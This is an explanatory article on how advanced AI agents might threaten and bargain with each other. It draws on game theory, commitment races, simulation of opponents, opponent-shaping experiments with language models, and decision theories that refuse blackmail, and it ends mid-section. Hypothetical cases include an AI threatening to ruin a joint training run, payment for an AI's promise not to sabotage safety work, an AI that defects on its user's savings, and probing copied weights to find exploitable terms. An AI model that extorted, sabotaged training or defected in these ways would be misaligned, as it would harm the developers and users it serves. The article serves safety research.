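# Threats and bargaining between advanced AI systems: resisting blackmail and the disadvantage of deciding first

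## What is a threat, and why would one AI make one against another?

Companies and governments are handing more decisions to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. When two agents work for parties who want the same thing, they have to bargain over it, and either may try to get more by threatening the other. Researchers in AI safety and game theory (the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide) study how such threats would work between capable AI systems, and how a developer could build an agent that nobody gains by threatening. Much of their vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in the 1950s about wage disputes, tariffs and massive retaliation.

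### Threats, offers, warnings and deterrents

A threat is an announcement that the sender will harm the recipient unless the recipient complies, where the harm is worth doing only for its effect on the recipient's choice. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial example. Alice announces that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob, or the AI agent that decides for him, withdraws from the local market. If Bob refuses and she runs the advertisements, she has wasted $100 making him worse off. Using a threat to get something from an agent is extortion or blackmail, and writers on AI bargaining tend to use the two words interchangeably, even when no secret is involved.

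A threat differs from a warning in that the sender would not do the harm if it could not affect the other's choice. Suppose Bob's agent never reads its messages and Alice knows this. If she then drops her plan to run the advertisements, her announcement was a threat. It was only a warning if she would run them anyway because they win her customers. Refusing an offer, by contrast, leaves the recipient exactly where he was, as when Bob turns down $100 from Alice to leave the market.

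Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, used the word "threat" more loosely but recognized the same distinction. A firm that announces it will cut its price if a competitor does is only reporting its incentives. A union that announces a costly strike over a few cents an hour has no incentive to strike, before or after a refusal, except that the announcement might work. By the test above, the price cut is a warning and the strike is a threat. A deterrent can be either, because the word describes a purpose, keeping someone from acting. A country deters by warning if it would fight an invader in any case, and by threat if it promises massive retaliation for a small encroachment.

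### The baseline problem

Threats and offers have the same logical form, "I will do C if and only if you do A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry gives the example of "your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Kiener's *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline situation against which to measure "worse" and "better".

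The baseline is often obvious, but sometimes the payoffs alone don't determine it. For example, two agents can earn $10 by working together and nothing apart, and one announces that it will walk away unless it gets $6. If the baseline is that they never met, refusing leaves the recipient no worse off, so the announcement is an offer of $4. If the baseline is the even split that both had expected, refusing leaves the recipient $5 worse off. The agent that walks away also loses $5, so walking away makes sense only as a way to influence the other agent, and the announcement is a threat.

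According to Stuart Armstrong's *extortion and trade negotiations*, extortion requires that the victim's surrender be the extorter's best outcome and leave the victim worse off than the default. Carrying out the threat must also involve some loss for the extorter and leave the victim worse off than the default. If carrying it out wouldn't leave the victim worse off, the exchange is ordinary haggling, in which each side keeps hinting that it will leave. Armstrong then shows that there may be little agreement about what the default is. If one party has all the food and the other all the water, both die without a trade, and it is unclear whether "both dead" can serve as a default when neither would let it happen.

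The same problem arises in moral philosophy. Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one morning proposes to skip the beating in return for some service. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick's answer was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. This correctly makes the proposal to the slave a threat, but it helps less with the $10, where each agent prefers the baseline that suits it. Two AI agents whose developers gave them different defaults could each think the other is extorting it.

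Another way to distinguish extortion from trade is to ask which reputation would help the recipient. A recipient is better off if others know that it never responds to extortion but does respond to offers of trade. This test is closer to what matters for designing an agent, but it replaces the question about defaults with the hard question of what others would do if they had different beliefs about how the recipient responds.

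### Credibility and commitment

Once Bob has refused, Alice only loses by running the advertisements. If Bob can see that, he has no reason to take her threat seriously. Alice can make the threat credible through a commitment, which is a binding restriction on her own future choices. A commitment is credible if the other side has good reason to believe it. As Schelling put it, the threatener has an incentive to bind himself because "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end".

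His central example is the sale of a house. The buyer values it at $20,000 and the seller knows this, so the seller would not believe a simple claim that the buyer will pay no more than $16,000. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $16,001, the house would now cost him $21,001, which is more than it is worth to him. He can prove that he will not pay that price by showing the seller the contract. By giving up the freedom to pay more, he has gained $4,000 over what he might have paid. The seller's one way out is to offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, so the strength of a commitment depends on how hard it is to renegotiate.

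Schelling listed other commitment devices. A union can stake its reputation with every other employer it deals with. A principal can send an agent whose instructions nobody has time to change. Whoever commits leaves the other side with what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid the accident, just as a driver who sees that another is going too fast to stop has to yield. The potential victim can use these devices too, if it moves early enough. Schelling's example is the police officer who writes the licence number on an unerasable ticket before speaking to the driver, so that threatening the officer achieves nothing. He observed that being out of town when a threat arrives does not help if the sender is already committed to it. And if both sides bind themselves by letters that cross in the post, they are stuck with incompatible positions, which is the danger behind what AI researchers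 now call commitment races.

### Two games

Two small games, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) notes, are the standard models of a bargaining problem. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses these payoffs, with the row driver's first:

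| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Go straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Chicken has two in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one where the other swerves. In a third, each driver randomly goes straight one time in ten. They then crash in one meeting out of a hundred and average −0.1 each, which is worse than if both always swerved. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel secures the equilibrium they prefer, because the other must now choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −10.

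In the Ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing. Three of the possible offers look like this, with the proposer's payoff first:

| Offer to the responder | Responder accepts | Responder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| $4 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |
| $1 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

A responder that considers only the money on offer takes the $1, and a proposer that foresees this offers no more. People in experiments often refuse such splits, even though they give up the money they were offered. A responder that had credibly committed to refusing anything under $5 would get $5 from a proposer that cared only about money, unless the proposer had first committed to a lower offer.

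### Why a credible threat works

Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects, treating everything the act does not cause as fixed. In Chicken, an agent that follows this rule swerves against a driver with no steering wheel, because the missing wheel is fixed and swerving (−1) is better than crashing (−10). The agent does this even though the other driver threw the wheel away only because they expected the agent to swerve. Similarly, if Bob follows causal decision theory, he leaves the market when leaving costs him $60 and the advertisements would cost him $200.

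In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that an agent is both a bully and a coward if it chooses entirely on expected consequences and ignores how its options arose. It threatens whoever seems likely to yield, and it yields to whoever has credibly threatened it. He presents these as strong claims that he holds only tentatively. DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that an agent following causal decision theory can commit itself in advance if it sees the danger coming. So the weakness applies to an agent that meets a threat unprepared. Whether a policy of refusal would protect it is a separate question.

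Suppose Bob's departure is worth $300 to Alice, and she has committed to spending the $100 if he refuses. If he gives in with probability q, she expects to gain 300q and lose 100(1 − q), so the threat is profitable on average if q is above 1/4. Threatening an agent known to give in costs her almost nothing. An agent is non-blackmailable when others expect it to give in too rarely for threats to be profitable.

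An agent has more reason to resist a threat if giving in would invite more of them. A pupil who hands over $5 of lunch money, and can expect the same demand on each of the next forty school days, stands to lose more than $200 and may prefer a bruise. Kokotajlo accepts that this reasoning protects even agents that care only about consequences in most of ordinary life, where the stakes are low. It fails when there is no next time, or when the threatened harm is so great that preventing future demands could not make up for it. He suspects that AI agents will be in that position more often than people, partly because their threats could be more devastating and partly because they may not believe that other powerful agents are watching for signs of weakness.

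Reputation can also help the threatener. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong considers one extorter with twenty targets. If one target resists, the extorter gains by punishing it, because the other nineteen are watching. The extorter may even hope for one resister. If there is instead one target and many possible extorters, the target gains by resisting, even if it suffers great harm. When there are only two parties and no audience, as with the superpowers in the Cold War, reputation with outsiders favours neither.

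### What is different about AI bargainers

All of this applies to people, but AI agents would bring new things to bargain over and, more importantly, new means of bargaining. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists possible subjects: the division of computing power among those with a claim to it, legal settlements, payment for an AI's labour or for its promise not to sabotage safety work, and the design of a successor. In the last case, two developers might agree to train a new system together and have their present AIs negotiate its model spec, the document that sets out how it should behave. If one AI threatened to ruin the training run unless its own developer's wishes came first, this would be a threat in the strict sense, since the ruined run would be a loss to both sides.

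Clifton expects machine intelligence to change agents' abilities to make credible commitments, to modify themselves or create successors, and to model other agents. Schelling's buyer needed a bet and a witness because nobody could check his intentions directly. An AI agent could show the other side its code or its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Weights are harder to read than code, but DiGiovanni suggests that tools for interpreting a model's internals are among the things AIs might develop to make their commitments verifiable. With such tools, an agent could show a conditional rule as well as a fixed demand. One of DiGiovanni's examples is a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half.

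Self-modification makes it easy for an AI to bind itself. Kokotajlo compares such an AI to Inigo Montoya, the swordsman in *The Princess Bride*, who needed his father's murder to form a lifelong vow of revenge; an AI would only have to alter its code. An agent can also bind itself by handing its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. The successor is like Schelling's negotiator with unalterable instructions, except that its goals can be fixed too.

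It is uncertain how much of this will be possible, and DiGiovanni's model does not assume that agents will be able to rewrite themselves in fine detail or check each other's source code. AIs also lack some of the signals people rely on, such as visible anger, and reading a program does not prove that it controls what the machine does. Clifton observes that close monitoring can expose a dangerous commitment while it is still being prepared, but can also encourage such commitments, because an agent has more reason to bind itself when others can see it do so.

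AI agents can be copied, which has no close human parallel. Someone who holds a copy of an agent's weights can run it against a thousand demands, find the worst terms it accepts, and then demand those terms from the original. A good enough simulation would allow much the same without a copy. The other side can then fit its own policy to the agent's answers, even though the agent may not yet have heard of the negotiation. This position is known as the epistemic vantage.

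## When does deciding first put an agent at a disadvantage?

The idea of an epistemic vantage comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk and decision theory, who presented a model of blackmail at a workshop. Armstrong (2010), in *The Blackmail Equation*, retold it as a story. Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude have had an affair, and the Baron is thinking of demanding money for his silence, even though exposure would ruin him too. The Countess can pay or refuse, and the Baron can then reveal the affair or stay silent. These are the payoffs, with the Baron's first:

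| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Baron reveals** | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| **Baron stays silent** | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the Countess does, revealing the affair costs the Baron 100. If he simply did what was best for him once she had decided, he would stay silent. She would foresee this and refuse, and both would get 0. To get any money he has to commit to a tactic, meaning a rule for what he will do after each of her choices. He has four, shown here with the Countess's payoff in brackets:

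| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not-a-word | silent (−10) | silent (0) | refuse | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | reveals (−110) | reveals (−100) | refuse | −100, −100 |
| Anti-blackmail | reveals (−110) | silent (0) | refuse | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | silent (−10) | reveals (−100) | pay | 10, −10 |

Blackmail is the only tactic that makes it better for her to pay, and the only one that leaves him with more than 0, so he commits to it and she pays.

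The Baron has to predict the Countess, but her choice depends on what she predicts about him, so the two could go on modelling each other forever. Armstrong's Baron avoids this by assuming, for each tactic he considers, that she would know he had adopted it. The Baron's program runs the Countess's code once on each of the four tactics and picks the tactic with the best result. The Countess's program runs the Baron's code until it produces a tactic, then picks the best reply. The two programs finish when run against each other, but Armstrong warns that they may loop forever against other programs.

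If the prediction is perfect, the Baron never has to carry out the threat, so it doesn't matter how much doing so would hurt him. Armstrong remarks that he could add a promise to burn down his own palace. If the prediction can be wrong, the same calculation as for Alice's advertisements shows that the Baron gains on average only if the Countess pays with a probability above 10/11, or above 100/101 if he would lose 1,000 by carrying out the threat. A reader objected under the post that the model assumes away the hardest part of the problem, which is credibly committing to something one would clearly rather not do.

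### The epistemic vantage

The Baron wins because of how the situation is set up, not because the Countess makes a mistake. Each program correctly works out what the other will do. He knows how she would respond to each of his tactics, and his tactics can depend on what she does, while she can only pay or refuse. He can bind himself to a tactic, and she believes that he has. She treats his tactic as a fact that she cannot influence, and he knows that she does. Yudkowsky called this position a superior epistemic vantage.

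Two agents cannot both have this advantage over each other. For the Baron to have it, the Countess must take his tactic as given while he compares his options. For her to have it too, he would have to take her tactic as given while she compared hers. Each would then be wrongly assuming that the other treats its decision as fixed. Armstrong admits that this argument is simplified. For example, the Countess may speculate about changing the Baron's mind, as long as both know that the speculation will never affect what she does.

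But a third person, such as the Countess's brother, the Archduke, can have the advantage over the Baron. The Archduke can then commit to shooting the Baron if the Baron uses either the blackmail or the blabbermouth tactic, so the Baron does best to leave the Countess alone.

The argument also doesn't establish which of two agents gets the advantage, or whether either does. Yudkowsky commented under the post that the Countess can be blackmailed only if she is designed in a particular way, and that she could instead decide not to pay, no matter what the Baron does.

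Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, has a similar structure but involves no threat. A very reliable predictor called Omega presents a player with two boxes. One contains £1,000. The other contains £1 million if Omega predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Omega's action depends on the player's choice, but the player cannot make that choice depend on Omega's rule. Like the Countess, the player has to accept the rule and then choose.

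Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is already in them. A player who follows it usually leaves with £1,000, while a player whom Omega expects to take one box leaves with £1 million. An agent can therefore benefit from being predictable to another that holds the vantage, depending on how the other uses it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that the predictor's rule in such puzzles is usually just part of the set-up. The Baron, by contrast, chooses whichever rule gets him the most.

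### Three ways of being first

Armstrong's readers disagreed about what "first" means in this story. One wrote that "who precommits first wins". Another answered that a program's source code determines from the start how it will respond, so the program doesn't become committed at some later moment. The Baron and the Countess are each first in some way. Her way of responding is fixed before he picks a tactic, he picks it before she pays, and she acts before he does.

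Deciding first can mean three things. An agent can be the first to bind itself where the other can see it. It can be the first to have a policy that others can predict, whether or not it wanted them to. Or it can choose when it knows less than the other will know. The differences show up in two games, Chicken and matching pennies. In Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the other gets −1. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails, and one player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the choices are the same and loses 1 to the other if they differ.

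In Chicken, a driver who visibly commits to going straight wins, because the other driver's best reply is to swerve. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit first. Committing first is a mistake in matching pennies, where the players' interests are exactly opposed and the best reply to a known choice hurts the chooser. A player who visibly commits to heads, for example, loses 1.

In matching pennies, being predictable hurts a player as much as announcing the choice. In Chicken, the effect depends on what others can predict. A driver whom everyone expects to go straight does as well as one with no steering wheel. But a driver whom everyone expects to swerve against a committed opponent gives others a reason to commit, and ends up with −1. The Countess is in the same position as the driver expected to swerve, since the Baron exploits her habit of giving the best reply. Her loss is an example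 of first-mover disadvantage, which an agent suffers when its policy is fixed or knowable before the other agent's, so that the other can adapt its own policy to it.

Choosing early makes no difference by itself. If the matcher's opponent in matching pennies seals a choice in an envelope an hour before the game, the matcher gains nothing unless they can see or guess it. In a game of chicken, a driver who secretly disables the steering gains no advantage, and gets −10 if the other driver has done the same. An agent that chooses with less knowledge loses whatever the missing knowledge would have been worth. For the matcher, learning the other player's choice is worth 1, because it turns an average payoff of 0 into a certain win.

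Knowing less can even help, if it stops others from applying pressure. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a collection of excerpts from Schelling's book, gives the example of a firm that hands the debts it is owed to a collecting agency and is then "unavailable to hear pleas or threats from the debtors".

### What randomising restores

A player who decides by tossing a fair coin averages 0 in matching pennies, even if the matcher knows the player is using a coin. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, makes the same point with rock-paper-scissors. Committing openly to rock lets the opponent win with paper, but committing openly to choose each move at random with equal probability does no harm. In every two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who commits to the best random mix does exactly as well as if nobody committed. This follows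 from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928.

When the players' interests partly overlap, committing to a mix can be better than not committing at all. Conitzer uses this game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The row player does better with Up whatever the other does, so the column player picks Left and both get 1. If the row player visibly commits to Down, the best reply is Right and the row player gets 2. Committing to play Down 51% of the time and Up 49% still makes Right the best reply and raises the row player's average to 2.49.

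Conitzer shows that the best commitment of this kind never leaves a player worse off than a Nash equilibrium would, if the other player breaks ties in the committed player's favour. The committed player can always announce the mix they would have used in equilibrium, and the other player's equilibrium strategy is still a best reply to it. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) reports a result by von Stengel and Zamir that does not need the tie-breaking assumption. They show that the lowest and highest payoffs the committed player can expect are at least as high as their lowest and highest equilibrium payoffs, respectively.

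In Chicken, a driver has no reason to randomize. If a driver is known to go straight with probability p, the other swerves whenever p is above 1/10. The driver's average payoff is then p, which is highest when the driver is certain to go straight.

These results assume that the other player sees the commitment and gives the best reply to it. They don't apply to the Countess, because the Baron has committed to a rule for responding to whatever she does.

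### When one player can simulate the other

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other before acting. The simulator learns exactly which action the other player will take and then plays the best response. The simulated player either doesn't learn of the simulation or cannot react to it.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage them. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble make $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect and walks away. If she can simulate it for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which the AI defects 7% of the time, while Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. On average, she makes $16,250 and Bobble makes $25,000.

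Some risk of defection has to remain, because Alice would not pay to simulate an AI that always cooperated. Across a wide range of simulation costs, she simulates at the same rate, five times in six, and the AI defects less as the cost falls. The old equilibrium, in which she walks away, also survives, so simulation makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In some games, letting the simulated player commit to an action would make both players better off than in any equilibrium of the original game. Apart from some cases with ties, adding simulation to such a game creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the original ones, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. The simulated player gains by being predictable, as in Newcomb's problem.

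In other games, simulation does harm. If the players' interests are exactly opposed, it can never help the simulated player. In matching pennies, simulation that uses no resources lowers that player's expected payoff from 0 to −1. Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two partners can each earn 100 from a joint business, and one of them then protects their share with a four-letter password. If the other can easily simulate the choice of password, they will steal the money. The first partner foresees this and turns down the business, so neither earns anything.

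Simulation can also hurt the simulator alone. In one small game without simulation, the player who would simulate gets 2 and the other player gets 1. Adding free simulation creates a second equilibrium in which these payoffs are reversed. In that equilibrium, the simulated player picks an action that would otherwise be a mistake, because it can count on the simulator to see it and adapt. Similarly, in Chicken, if somebody pays the simulator to simulate, so that it always does, the only equilibrium left is for the simulator to swerve and the other driver to go straight.

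This looks like the opposite of the Blackmail Equation, where the Baron gains by being able to read the Countess. But Kovařík and colleagues assume a simulator that always gives the best reply to what it sees, and so never carries out a costly threat. The Baron can read the Countess and also bind himself to do something that would hurt them both. In a game like Chicken, an agent that can read the other but cannot commit will swerve when it sees that the other has committed to driving straight.

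The model also assumes that simulation reveals the outcome of any random choice. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), the simulator learns only the probabilities. Against a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors at random, learning the exact move wins every game, while learning the probabilities is useless. A simulator that learns only the probabilities also can't discover a randomly chosen password, so in some games this kind of simulation helps both players but learning the exact action does not.

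The same protection makes it harder to build trust. In the follow-up's version of the trust game, Alice can gain $20,000 or lose $100,000, and checking Bob's robot costs $2,000. If Bob expects her to check, he has no reason to send a robot that cooperates more than about 83% of the time, which is just enough for her to trust it. Trusting this robot earns her nothing on average, so she cannot recover the $2,000. She stops checking, Bob's robot defects, and she walks away, just as she would without simulation. The paper proves that this kind of simulation cannot make both players better off in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting and never picks a response when another would be better for both.

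The result changes if Alice can also trust the robot partially, with a smaller gain of $10,000 and a smaller possible loss of $25,000. Bob's robot must now cooperate about 88% of the time, or she will switch from full to partial trust. Alice then profits enough to make checking worthwhile, and both she and Bob gain. Simulation can also help when the players face a coordination problem as well as a trust problem. The paper proves that deciding whether this kind of simulation helps is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case.

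### An AI whose design is fixed early

Suppose a developer finishes an AI, and stronger systems can then study it for years. The AI has become predictable before they have, and it knows less about them than they know about it. This hurts the AI if they find that it gives in to a certain kind of demand, because they then have a reason to make that demand. Finding a commitment that they have to work around would instead help the AI, as having no steering wheel helps the driver.

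Some of an AI's decisions will be like matching pennies, such as choosing passwords or deciding which shipments to inspect. The AI can protect itself in these cases by drawing random numbers when it acts, from a source that its copies do not share. Random numbers generated from a stored seed would not protect it, because anyone with a copy of the AI and the seed could reproduce them. Hiding such choices does not help an agent that gives in to every credible threat, because the threatener already knows how it will respond.

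An early AI may also be harder to study in practice than it is in the models. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that simulation is perfectly reliable, but they note that an agent's owner could hand over fake code or change the real code later. A capable agent might also be able to tell whether it is being simulated.

An AI that keeps learning is not necessarily safer. In an experiment by Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, two copies of a small language model played simple games for many rounds. One copy was an ordinary learner, which adjusted itself after every 20 rounds and treated its opponent as a fixed part of its surroundings. The other, the shaper, adjusted itself only after the learner had done so five times, so its training rewarded it for influencing how the learner changed. The average payoffs per round were:

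| | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching pennies** | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** (different payoffs from those above) | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

When two ordinary learners played Chicken, one learned to go straight and the other to swerve, but which one went straight varied between runs. The shaper almost always got the outcome it preferred. In matching pennies, its wins were split about equally between heads and tails, which suggests that the learner varied its choices in a predictable way. Giving one agent a summary of past play did not produce these results unless it was also trained the way the shaper was.

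The learner shares the Countess's weakness, because it takes the other's behaviour as given and adapts to it. The shaper never saw the learner's code and influenced it only through repeated play. The same method could also help both sides: in a game where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, each player's average payoff rose from 1.30 to 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one model, with about 2 billion parameters, and its moves were single words. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how large models would fare in open-ended negotiations.

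*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* makes the much stronger claim that distant superintelligences will by default exploit any AI that its designers have not built carefully enough, including the first superintelligent systems built for a single limited task. The experiment does not support so broad a claim, since the shaper and the learner played each other for thousands of rounds.

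### When the order of commitments matters

In the examples so far, only one side could commit to a rule. Landis and Schwartzbach (*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, 2023) let several agents commit, one after another. Their absolute commitments are irrevocable and can depend on what the other agents commit to. Their main example is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that others can usually read and that runs without its creator's control.

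Landis and Schwartzbach begin with a game much like the Baron's. One agent has a coin and can give it to another, who can then set off a nuclear war. Without commitments, the owner keeps the coin, because nobody would start a war over it. If the other agent can first commit to starting a war unless it gets the coin, the owner hands the coin over. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if adding commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. They consider only equilibria in which no player relies on an empty threat. For example, a game is resilient if its equilibrium is already every player's favourite outcome, because nobody can gain by making a threat.

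Small details can decide whether a game is resilient. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow systems, which hold a buyer's payment until a seller delivers. In one, both sides pay a deposit. The seller can commit to sending the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the delivery of the right one. If the item is worth more to the buyer than the price plus the deposit, the buyer does better by complying and losing the deposit. The attack works only if the seller commits first. It also assumes a seller who is willing to hurt the buyer when doing so costs the seller nothing, because the seller makes no money from it.

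The other system is resilient because it sends disputes to an arbiter who sometimes makes mistakes, so a seller who provoked a false dispute might lose it.

The order in which agents commit matters more when one commitment can depend on another. British prime ministers write secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose the enemy can read the letter. A prime minister who commits first can deter an attack by ordering retaliation. But if the enemy has already ordered its submarines to strike in response to any letter that orders retaliation, writing one brings on the attack.

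An ally of the victim can sometimes defeat a threat, but only by committing early enough. In an example with three agents, an extorter threatens an action that would leave the next move to the victim's ally. The ally would then choose the option it prefers, which is worst for the victim, so the victim gives in. If the ally commits before the extorter does, it can promise to choose the other option, which is bad for the extorter and bearable for the victim, so the extorter gains nothing by making the threat.

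This no longer works if the ally commits last. By then the others have committed, and keeping the promise would only make the ally worse off, so nobody expects the ally to make it. Similarly, Landis and Schwartzbach prove in general that if commitments by some agents can change a game's outcome, letting one more agent commit after all of them cannot make the game resilient again.

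## Does a policy of refusing threats protect the agent that holds it?

Yudkowsky suggests that the Countess could decide not to pay, whatever the Baron does. Once he has committed himself, though, she loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so she seems to have a reason to pay. Under two closely related theories of rational choice, she should still refuse, because the way she responds to threats also affects whether she receives any.

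### How an agent arrives at refusal

Wei Dai proposed the first of them, updateless decision theory, in 2009. An agent that follows it chooses a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. It picks the policy that looked best before it observed anything. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, apply this to blackmail. The reasoning goes as follows:

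1. The agent can have a policy of paying when threatened or a policy of refusing.
2. If its policy is to pay, the blackmailer predicts this and makes the threat, and the agent loses the price.
3. If its policy is to refuse, the blackmailer predicts that too. The threat would then bring in nothing and might be costly to carry out, so the blackmailer doesn't make it.
4. Refusing is therefore the better policy. If a threat arrives anyway, the agent does what its policy prescribes and refuses.

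An agent that follows causal decision theory, by contrast, starts from the threat it has already received, and pays.

The second theory is functional decision theory, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes as a generalization of Dai's. The agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function, and assumes that anyone who predicts it accurately has in effect computed the same function. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6288 and 1048. If one of them correctly gave a different answer, the other would too. Likewise, when the agent imagines refusing, it must also imagine that an accurate blackmailer foresaw the refusal.

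The difference from causal decision theory comes down to one term in a formula:

- Causal: choose the act *a* that maximizes E[V | do(act = *a*), *x*]
- Functional: choose the act *a* that maximizes E[V | do(F(*x*) = *a*)]

E[V] is the expected value of the outcome, *x* is what the agent has observed, and F is its decision function. "Do" means setting one variable by hand and recomputing everything that depends on it. The causal agent leaves the blackmailer's prediction unchanged because the act does not cause it, while the functional agent recomputes the prediction because it depends on F. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which F produces a whole policy, which makes their theory updateless as well.

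### The blackmail dilemmas

In the Mechanical Blackmail case, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts the agent perfectly and runs the program only if she expects the agent to pay.

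A causal agent that gets the blackmailer's letter pays, since it would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. So does an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which says to choose the act you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen. Both would have paid beforehand to commit themselves to refusing. The functional agent compares a world in which it pays and loses $1,000 with one in which it refuses and the blackmailer never runs the program, so it refuses and is not blackmailed.

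A functional agent never receives the letter if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, so Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time. Refusing costs $900 on average in this case and paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses even after receiving the letter. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and the agent would pay. (The paper gives 0.011%, but by its own method refusing would then cost only $110.) The theory therefore prescribes refusal only when the error rate is below the price divided by the harm, here 0.1%.

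Another dilemma involves no threat in the strict sense, because the sender cannot affect the harm. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, Evidential Blackmail, an AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will not pay.

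The evidential agent pays because, given that the message has arrived, paying would mean no scandal and a $100 million loss, while refusing would mean a scandal and a $150 million loss. But the payment does not prevent a scandal. An AI with a policy of paying loses $100.2 million on average, and one with a policy of refusing loses $0.6 million.

Causal and functional agents both refuse, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with XOR Blackmail, a version in which the agent's house may have termites. Suppose it does, and the agent has refused to pay. The causal agent concludes that if it had paid, it would have received the same letter and lost the money as well, even though this would mean a perfect predictor had been wrong. The functional agent concludes that if it had paid, the letter would never have come.

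An agent that follows causal decision theory and foresees ordinary blackmail can bind itself to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail thought experiment shows the limits of this strategy. A researcher can release a virus that will cost both the researcher and an AI $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident the AI will pay. The researcher already has a copy of the AI's original code, but the AI can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

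A causal agent turns down the chance to rewrite itself. It reasons that the researcher will study the copy, and that nothing it does to itself now can affect what the copy does. If the copy would rewrite itself, the researcher will not release the virus anyway. If the copy would not, the researcher will release it, and the agent would rather be free to pay. In one version of the problem, the agent would give up $49 million to avoid being made to refuse. Choosing policies instead of acts does not help if the agent still counts only causal effects. It also has to recognize that its decision and the copy's are the same decision.

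| | Causal | Evidential | Causal, but choosing policies | Updateless or functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mechanical Blackmail** | pays | pays | refuses | refuses |
| **XOR Blackmail** | refuses | pays | refuses | refuses |
| **Retro Blackmail** | pays | not worked out | pays | refuses |

The Retro Blackmail case should worry a developer who trains an AI to reason causally and trusts it to correct its own weaknesses later, because anyone who kept a copy of the early version could still exploit the AI after it has changed itself.

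### When refusing costs less than paying

These dilemmas have a single blackmailer who acts on a prediction. In practice, some threateners will not predict the agent's response, or will have committed in advance to ignoring refusals. Suppose a share *s* of threateners make threats only when they expect payment, and a share *r* make threats regardless and carry out the harm if the agent refuses. Each threatener demands a payment P and threatens a harm H. Assume for now that the selective threateners always predict correctly.

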